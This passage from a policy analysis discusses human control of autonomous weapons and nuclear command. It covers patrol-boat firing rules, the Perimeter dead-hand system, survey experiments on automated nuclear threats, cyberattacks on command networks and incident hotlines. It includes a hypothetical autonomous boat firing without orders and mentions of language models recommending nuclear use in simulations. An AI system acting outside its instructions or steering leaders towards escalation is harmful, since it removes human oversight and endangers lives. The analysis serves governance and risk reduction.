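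A rival could fill the zone with coast guard ships and armed fishermen, which the rule wouldn't cover. It could also broadcast false satellite-navigation signals to draw a boat across the line, then complain about the violation. The rule would hurt distant navies more than nearby ones. A navy based nearby could replace its boats with crewed ships within hours, while a distant one would lose its cheapest way of being present. The zone also wouldn't stop attacks by weapons that outrange it. A circle of 20 nautical miles would keep gunboats apart, but a missile boat could still fire from 60 miles away.

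### Submarines and the Himalayan border

Prize law shows that a rule can break down when following it exposes a weapon to attack. For centuries, it required a warship to stop a merchant vessel, search it and provide for the crew's safety before destroying it. A surface warship could do this at little risk, but a submarine had to come to the surface, where a single gun or a collision could sink it. In the First World War the British increased that risk with "Q-ships", armed vessels disguised as merchant ships that opened fire once a submarine had surfaced. Germany tried several partial restrictions on submarine attacks and dropped them in February 1917, which helped to bring the United States into the war.

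States reaffirmed the rule for submarines in a 1936 protocol, but the major navies abandoned it again in the Second World War. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal declined to base German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, partly because British and American submarines had fought in much the same way. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the incentives to break the rules were too strong and that the rules had failed to adapt.

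A shoot-second boat also has to expose itself before it may fire, and a fishing vessel with a hidden missile could exploit this as the Q-ships did. But the submarine's captain was risking his crew in a war for national survival. A navy that loses an uncrewed boat in peacetime loses only money and some prestige, so it can keep the rule for longer. The precedent is most useful as an argument against applying the rule to large, expensive uncrewed ships, and against expecting it to last once a war has started.

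The India–China border agreements limit how soldiers may fight instead of asking them to judge intent. The 1996 agreement forbids either country to open fire within two kilometres of the line separating their forces. In June 2020 troops fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the Indian troops were armed but did not use their weapons because long-standing practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements was not to use them in face-offs.

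His reply is fairly good evidence that the agreements affected what soldiers did, though he was also defending the government against criticism. Two nuclear-armed states might have avoided gunfire without them. The restraint also weakened that September, when soldiers fired warning shots on the border for the first time in decades and each side blamed the other. CNAS reports that some Indians think both armies now regularly violate the agreements.

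A flat ban on firing inside a mapped strip is easier to implement in software than any test of intent. A navy could lock an uncrewed boat's gun whenever the boat was within the strip, and the lock would hold even in a brawl that would test a soldier's discipline. The Galwan deaths suggest that boats that can't shoot would ram, jam and entangle one another instead. This could still kill people on crewed ships nearby, but it would leave governments more time to respond than an exchange of missiles would.

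### What governments allow

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt. Leys observed that the 2012 version warned of "unintended engagements" without dealing with the law on starting a war.

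The 2023 directive seems to have stayed in force through 2025, but a change may be close. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons (*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva). The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public. There is still no agreement on the definitions, which Tan (2026) argues for updating in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

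NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* relays Bloomberg's account of a revision to American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine covers choosing targets in battle, so it doesn't settle who may fire the first shot in a crisis.

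On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Congress may set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but this doesn't make them law.

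China has come closest to addressing the start of a war. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, which Leys quotes, argued that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold of war and make wars more frequent, but it did not say when such a weapon may lawfully fire first. The paper also sought to restrict only a narrow class of weapons; one criterion was that nobody can stop them once they have started. A patrol boat with a working off switch would fall outside that definition. Russia's paper of the same year did not address first use. Russia has since opposed a new treaty, holding that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons.

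The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants much tighter limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to operate only for limited times, in limited areas without civilians, and under a person who could intervene and switch them off. The ICRC notes that militaries already supervise almost all their autonomous weapons in real time.

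The ICRC mentions the danger of escalation, but its proposals concern conduct within a war. An autonomous boat could sink a foreign warship beside an empty reef and still satisfy nearly all of them, since a warship is a military target and no civilians would be nearby. Only the requirement for human supervision might prevent the attack, and it doesn't specify whether the supervisor must approve the attack in advance or only be able to stop it.

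## Human control over nuclear launch and attacks on nuclear command

Governments disagree about whether a person must approve each shot from a patrol boat, but several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers only one step in a process in which sensors detect a possible attack, officers assess the warning, advisers present options, a leader decides, and crews carry out the order. Software could influence all the information and advice the leader receives, even if a person makes the decision.

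### From the sensor to the launch crew

| Step | What AI could do | What a person would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite and radar data | Watch the display |
| Assessment | Combine reports into one estimate that an attack is real | Pass the estimate on |
| Advice | Write the summary and rank the responses | Brief the leader |
| Decision | Nothing | Choose a response |
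| Launch | Send the order and assign targets | Carry out the order |

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes what could go wrong if AI software were used to warn of a nuclear attack. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which reflect their own ideas of how an enemy would strike. An adversary or a third party might also feed it false data. And a government that trusted the software completely might cut the number of officers who check its warnings.

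The same software could also give a leader more time. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine arrives in ten minutes, detection takes two, and sending a launch order takes three. That leaves five minutes for assessment, advice and the decision. Software that halves the detection time would add one minute. Horowitz thinks the extra time could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

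Errors at the advice stage are harder to notice. If staff present a leader with three options, all of them strikes, the leader still chooses freely, but a machine may have produced the list. Language models have recommended nuclear use in some simulated crises, and War on the Rocks warns that such tools could bias real decisions towards escalation.

Some steps that follow the decision to launch nuclear weapons have been automated for decades. According to Horowitz, a person must activate the American Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivers the launch order to dispersed commanders.

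### The false alarm of 1983 and the Soviet dead hand

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre explain in War on the Rocks that the number of missiles seemed too small and that early-warning radars had not detected them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that Petrov knew the system was new and untested.

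Petrov had no launch authority, and his superiors might also have noticed the missing radar confirmation, so it is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. A programmer could have written his two checks into the software, but only if someone had thought of them beforehand. Petrov worked out during the alarm what a real attack should look like.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system for retaliating if its leaders were dead. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once somebody activated it, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it found such signs, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on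 how Perimeter functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. Some form of it may still be active.

Perimeter therefore left the last step to a person, but that person would have relied mainly on the machine's report that his leaders were gone. The Petrov alarm would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because nothing had exploded and Moscow could still communicate.

A system that ensures retaliation even if a country's leader is killed could in principle make a crisis safer, because the leader can wait to see whether an alarm is real. This may have been part of Perimeter's appeal, since Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War and so could not have used it to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite supporters of an American version, who argue that stealthy and hypersonic missiles leave people too little time to order a response.

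Both conditions could arise without a first strike. In a conventional war, bombing and jamming may already have cut the link to the leadership. A single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident at a missile base, would then be enough to pass the decision to the officer in the bunker. Requiring two signs of an attack gives much less protection when a war makes both more likely.

### An automated nuclear threat

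A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to win a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation would make the threat more believable, since a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless somebody has programmed it to.

Their test of this idea first appeared as a preprint, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO countries if they use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin keeps control of the launch decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence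 have confirmed that he has given the order.

| Sample | Design | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | Each saw one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Each saw one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
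| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | Each saw both versions | About 39% in both | About 9 points higher |

In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The second survey dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Among the MPs, nine percentage points is about ten people. Since every MP saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were testing.

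The MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat even though they thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or thought backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot show which is correct.

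Another result weakens the case for automation as a threat. In the first survey, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake even if NATO complied, by more than 13 points. A threat gives the victim a reason to comply only if compliance makes it safer:

danger avoided by complying = chance of a launch if NATO intervenes − chance of a launch if it does not

Automation raised both chances by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might still encourage the target to back down. That makes sense only if Russia would switch the machine off once it got its way, because giving in would not remove the danger if Russia left it on to protect its gains.

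The risk of a mistaken launch also grows the longer the machine is on. Suppose that, on average, once in ten years sensors report a NATO attack that isn't happening and the software fails to catch the error. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 0.8% if the machine is on for a month and 10% if it is on for a year. The rate would probably be higher in a crisis, because more aircraft would be in the air. Perimeter would launch only after an explosion, but a false detection like the one Petrov faced could trigger the system in this scenario.

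In a real crisis, nobody could rely on intelligence agencies to confirm that an automated launch system was switched on. Horowitz and Scharre have argued that rivals would not believe some threats of this kind, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions, and rivals could not inspect the software. If automation makes a threat more effective, a government also has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated its launch decisions.

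Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a claim doesn't need to be certain to worry people, particularly if it comes from a leader who is losing a war. But doubt would weaken the effect. If the effect were proportional to the perceived probability that the machine existed, a 12-point effect would shrink to about 3 points when a government put that probability at one in four. Bluffing would be cheaper than building the machine, and a rival would know that. Even so, the rival would have to plan for the possibility that the claim was true.

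### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

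The sentence covers only the decision. It leaves out warning, assessment, advice and the transmission of orders, as well as uncrewed nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on nuclear command. It also doesn't specify who must decide, how much time they must have or what information they need, so a decision by an officer in a Perimeter bunker would satisfy it. The statement is not legally binding and provides no way to check compliance.

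Later accounts have sometimes described the agreement too broadly. According to a caption published with an article by Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, in the Arms Control Association's journal, the two presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. The American text doesn't mention execution.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends this commitment to the warning and advice the president receives. In July 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a working paper on human control. The word "critical" still lets each government decide which actions the commitment covers.

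AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points to Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Because it is a statute, it is harder to change than a posture review, which a new administration can replace. Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, although it inherited the best-known semi-automated system.

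In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, the United Nations reported. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record of the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against.

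The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American delegation's objection that a companion resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, could lead to a "global governance regime". The American vote shows that nuclear powers prefer promises they word themselves. It doesn't show that Washington has abandoned its pledge, because a government can consistently support human control of the launch decision and oppose UN oversight of the whole command system.

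China's account of Xi's September 2026 visit to the White House included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control," according to War on the Rocks. That wording covers far more than nuclear weapons but commits neither government to anything specific.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding multilateral ban on automated nuclear launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They concede that checking compliance would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible, but think states would face more serious consequences for breaking their promise if it were formal.

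### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles

CNAS's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would keep a crew with the weapon. A bomber crew can question a strange order or turn back after losing contact, but an uncrewed bomber that lost its link would have to follow its program. A rival that found an uncrewed bomber off its coast could not tell whether anyone still controlled it.

In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he planned for the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew and particularly liked having a person involved in the nuclear mission. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, and in 2018 Putin described an underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon. He announced a test in October 2025, though outsiders dispute how close the vehicle is to service.

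Horowitz also presents the opposing argument, that a country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if uncrewed platforms could keep some of them at sea or in the air for months, where a first strike would be less likely to destroy them. He still expects most countries to avoid such platforms because they value control, but he calls Russia a large exception.

Any ban would also have to define an uncrewed vehicle. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, and no state with nuclear missiles would sign a rule that banned them. A workable version would prohibit sending out an uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle before anybody had decided to use the weapon. Like a missile, Poseidon would be allowed if Russia launched it only after that decision. It would break the rule if it waited for years off the American coast, as some descriptions suggest it could. Russia would probably insist that Poseidon is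 a torpedo rather than an uncrewed vehicle.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A government can keep a person in charge of its own launch decision and still use software that frightens its rival into launching. Suppose the southern state's automated cyber defence finds an intruder in a network that carries missile warnings. It traces the intrusion to a relay station in the northern state and disables the station, as its designers intended. The relay also carries messages to northern missile crews, so northern commanders lose contact with part of their nuclear force in the middle of a crisis, as they might if a first strike were about to begin.

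They would have little reason to believe that the software was only defending itself. An attacker would want to cut their communications before its missiles arrived, and the intrusion that prompted the response may have been ordinary spying. Horowitz notes that some countries mix nuclear and conventional command systems, so even an attack aimed at conventional systems could disable both. CSIS warns that a state attacking an adversary's algorithms must be careful not to blind the adversary and trigger a dead-hand response. Loss of contact with the leadership was one of the two conditions Perimeter checked for.

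Even measures confined to a state's own networks could alarm a rival. Software that detected a possible intrusion might disconnect warning systems from the internet, change codes and move nuclear messages to backup channels. The rival's intelligence service would see what looked like a shift to wartime nuclear communications and might conclude that an attack was coming.

In September 2026, Sisson and Jiang, writing from an American and a Chinese perspective in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, proposed that the two countries reserve certain decisions for people, including decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command and on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The proposal fills a gap in the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not attacks on command systems that can affect that decision.

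The rule would still allow a president to order an attack on nuclear command. A victim that trusted the rule would treat any such attack as deliberate, as it would a patrol boat's first shot if firing required human approval. In a crisis, this could be worse than being unsure whether the attack was intended.

The required approval also needs a definition. An officer who approves a month-long operation against "military communications" has made a human decision, but he may not know that the software will reach a nuclear relay in the third week. A stricter rule would require the software to stop when it detected signs of a nuclear system and wait for new approval. The software would have to detect those signs without a list of the rival's nuclear networks, which no government is likely to provide. The two governments could instead promise never to let automated defences act outside their own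 networks during a crisis. That rule is simpler to program, but it would leave some attackers free to continue.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Two conditions that helped Cold War arms control also apply here. Both sides fear a nuclear war that nobody intended, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the problem. Leaders who want to keep the launch decision for themselves would also give up little by accepting a ban on automated launch. Horowitz thinks this desire for control, together with militaries' interest in weapons that work, makes full automation less likely than many have warned.

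Cold War negotiators could limit missiles and bombers because satellites could count them, and nuclear tests because seismographs could detect them. A warning algorithm has no comparable outward sign. A state can copy it or change it overnight, and much of the same software may serve civilian purposes. Of the rules discussed here, the ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles is most like those earlier limits because it covers physical objects, but a satellite could not show whether a bomber carried a crew or a nuclear bomb.

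Restraint will therefore have to depend much more on self-interest, and less on inspection, than it did in the past. A state's interest in restraint is weakest when it fears losing its weapons in a first strike. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that enough of their arsenal would survive to retaliate. That confidence depends partly on what their rivals do. A rival's networks of drones and sensors that follow mobile missile launchers or submarines could lead a government to consider launching on warning or delegating launch authority in advance, even if the rival never put AI into its own nuclear command.

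Horowitz doubts that tracking mobile launchers and submarines will work as well as some people fear. A launcher can move before a missile reaches it, and watching the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. But a government worried about its survival may act on the fear before anyone knows whether the technology works. Limiting efforts to track a rival's nuclear forces may therefore do more to keep people in charge of launch than another statement about human control.

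### When approval becomes a formality

In September 2026 the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She was discussing conventional targeting, but officers in a nuclear warning centre could find it as hard to challenge the software as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

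The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Petrov using a modern system that gives him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once and requires him to acknowledge each one. With 40 alerts and six minutes, he would have nine seconds for each. If the software instead combined everything into one figure, such as a 94% chance of attack, he might not notice the missing radar confirmation, which he used to reject the alarm in 1983.

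Human control can fail without anybody breaking a pledge. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that corrupt data or a compromised model can lead to unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the United States, Russia and China are all adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure but have not agreed on what meaningful human control requires in practice.

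It is uncertain how often officers would defer to such systems, and Samotin (2026) describes the evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI as limited. Horowitz expects trust to change over time, because people tend to rely too heavily on a new technology at first, may then distrust it even after it has improved, and only later learn how far to trust it. Officers have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so they could remain overconfident in a warning system for years without finding out.

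Governments could create some of that experience by running unannounced exercises at warning centres, in which the software reports a convincing attack that the raw sensor data contradict. Safeguards would keep the exercise from reaching real launch crews. If officers accepted nine out of ten false reports, their approval would be a formality, whatever the official policy. The results would also show whether officers needed more time or a separate display for each sensor.

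Officers also need to know that refusing won't ruin their careers. Petrov said he was reprimanded after the false alarm for failing to keep his log properly.

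## Advance notice, incident reports and hotlines

If the patrol boat fires without orders, often only its owner knows that the attack was unintended. A government can share such information by giving notice before an activity that might look like an attack, explaining an incident while it is still going on, or reviewing the incident with the other side afterwards. Notice can go out days ahead and a review can take months, but an explanation is most useful in the first few minutes. During the Cold War, governments set up separate arrangements for each.

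### Notice before an activity

A country watching a missile test on radar can mistake it for the start of an attack. In their 1971 agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce test launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country. A 1988 agreement extended this to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. It requires the launching country to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

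A state that receives notice of a missile test doesn't have to trust the sender, because it can compare the notice with what its radar detects. An attacker could announce a test and fire a real warhead, but the notice covers only one missile on a known path, and a first strike would need hundreds.

Advance notice also has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never got to the officers on duty, who reported a possible attack. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time in a real alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was.

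European states applied the same idea to armies. As Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 35 states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and invite observers, all voluntarily. The Helsinki rules called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The 1986 Stockholm Document lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and added inspections. The Vienna Document, which followed in 1990, now sets the threshold at 9,000. It exempts surprise exercises from the 42-day notice requirement, and Russia has often used that exemption.

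The Vienna Document also lets a state ask a neighbour about unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. In February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia about the troops on its border, and Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia did not reply. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The rule didn't restrain Russia, but Russia's silence was a warning. According to War on the Rocks, this is the benefit of measures that cannot deter aggression.

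In March 2023 Russia stopped supplying information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that Russia nevertheless kept sending notices of missile launches to the United States. Russia probably treated the two differently because data on brigades and their equipment help an enemy in a land war, whereas a launch notice reveals little that radar wouldn't show and protects the sender from a mistaken nuclear response. Notices about autonomous systems are most likely to continue when relations are bad if they also reveal little and protect the sender.

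The European thresholds don't suit uncrewed forces, because they are based on numbers of soldiers, tanks and guns. A navy could send 500 uncrewed boats to sea with a few hundred people ashore and stay far below the threshold of 9,000 troops. A new threshold would have to be based on the number of craft, and could perhaps be lower near a disputed reef. The notice could follow the 1988 format and give the dates, the area, the number of craft and what they will do if they lose their data link. It needn't describe the software. A rival that had read the notice would not mistake fifty boats leaving port together for an assault.

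### Explaining an incident while it lasts

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line in June 1963. They chose two telegraph circuits, one by cable and one by radio, over a telephone because leaders feared that a hurried conversation through interpreters would cause new misunderstandings. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless texts so that each side would soon discover a fault.

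The hotline was most useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and a US carrier launched aircraft towards it. Soviet crews nearby could have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt. While the aircraft were still flying, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate.

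A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The two governments used the hotline again in the 1973 war, but Leonid Brezhnev sent his most alarming message, that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own, through the Soviet ambassador. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide.

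The 1971 agreement requires each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement also requires notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference. The duties to notify and disable would suit a runaway patrol boat very well, but the agreement would not apply if the boat fired a machine gun beside a reef, because no nuclear weapon would be involved.

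Presidents had little reason to handle routine notices themselves, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock to exchange messages in fixed formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A line for preventing misunderstandings can therefore also carry accusations, and the recipient has to be willing to read them.

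China has sometimes been unwilling to take American calls. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but they usually have to arrange a call first. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had tried a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

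China's refusal is stronger evidence against hotlines between ministers than against incident messages. A minister who takes a call shows that he is prepared to talk, which Beijing didn't want to show that day, but a duty officer can acknowledge a written form without conceding anything. The two governments could agree that each desk must confirm receipt within a minute or two and need not reply further. They would still need to use the channel often. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and hourly tests of the channel would establish that habit in a very modest form.

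### A minimum incident message

A message about an autonomous system has to be short enough for a tired officer to fill in correctly. Six entries would cover what the other side needs to decide whether to hold fire.

| Entry | Example for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| System | Uncrewed patrol boat, hull number 14, one machine gun |
| Place | Four miles north of the reef, heading south at 12 knots |
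| Time | Fired one burst at 06:14 UTC |
| Was the act ordered? | No officer ordered it. Cause not yet known |
| Is control restored? | Gun disabled at 06:17. Boat still not answering steering commands |
| Request | Do not fire on our other boats. Stay two miles clear until 07:30. You may disable hull 14 if it approaches you |

The form's fourth entry should offer four answers: an officer ordered the act, the system followed a standing instruction, the system acted outside its instructions, or the sender doesn't know. A plain yes or no wouldn't cover a shot fired under a standing instruction, such as the earlier two-mile rule. Reporting a standing instruction will be awkward for the sender, but it is the most useful answer for the recipient, which can then keep its ships outside two miles.

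Incident reports must allow a state to say that it does not yet know the cause, because first explanations are often wrong. On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Its defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Five months later the Indian air force said that three officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed them. If Pakistan had relied on the first account in deciding how to respond, the second would have looked like proof that India had lied.

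The fifth entry covers the gun separately from the steering, because the sender may regain control of one and not the other. If the sender leaves the entry blank, the captain has to assume that the boat may fire again. He can learn what the sender fears from the request in the last entry. The request also has a time limit, so that it can't become a permanent claim to the water around the reef.

A light or broadcast from the boat would reach the captain sooner, but the boat may not detect its own fault. The government's message comes later, and a named officer is responsible for it. It should give the same hull number as any signal from the boat, so the captain can match them.

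The remaining questions can wait for a fuller report after, say, thirty days, when engineers may know the cause. The report should give the recipient the position record and the time of each command to compare with its own radar tracks, and explain what the owner has changed in the rest of the fleet. A meeting like INCSEA's annual review could examine the report.

### Minutes against seconds

How long the message takes depends mainly on who has to approve it. The following times are illustrative.

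| Step | Minutes without preparation | Minutes with an agreed form |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports the shot | 1 | 1 |
| Officer checks and writes the message | 8 | 2 |
| Superiors approve it | 20 | 0 |
| Translation and sending | 6 | 1 |
| Recipient passes it to its ships | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 7 |

The agreed form saves time mainly by letting the duty officer send the first message without approval. Ministries will resist that, because an admission in the first minutes may commit the government to an account of the incident. They would agree more easily if a rule made the first message provisional and barred both sides from treating it as an acceptance of blame.

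Even a hotline message that takes only seven minutes to arrive would be far too late to save the two boats, or the crew of a ship already under fire. In the earlier model, with one response every five seconds, seven minutes allow 84 responses, and the boats reach the limit of their weapons at the 22nd. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 60 nautical miles in about six minutes, so it might arrive before the message about it.

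People take longer to make the decisions that follow, so the message can still influence them. An admiral has to decide whether to attack the base the boats came from. Officers along the coast may be about to switch other patrols to automatic return fire, and a head of government may be drafting an ultimatum or putting missile crews on alert. If the southern navy sees ships racing towards the reef to recover a disabled boat, the message can also stop the rescue from turning into a second fight, as Johnson's did.

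If both sides' boats automatically pause after five responses, the firing lasts about 25 seconds, and the officers need an explanation before the boats may resume. A one-minute pause would end before any message arrived. The pause has to last longer than the slowest realistic message takes to arrive, which is a reason to practise sending one and record the time.

The BrahMos flew for about seven minutes, so India could hardly have warned Pakistan before it landed. India could have called within the hour on the hotline between the two armies' operations directors, but it did not admit the incident until 11 March, the day after Pakistan announced it. Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile was unarmed, killed nobody and landed in a calm period. If it had hit a barracks during a border crisis, two days of silence would have been much more dangerous.

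### The channel announced in September 2026

The newest arrangement grew out of trade talks. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks, American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would also notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

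ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces what each government published after the summit. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council described a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange of views is to take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. A White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) says both leaders agreed to use "SI", but the Chinese text doesn't use the term.

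The missing definition of an incident matters more than the terminology. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. Bessent said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

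*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, identifies the same gaps. According to the post, the talks had to settle which incidents each side must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

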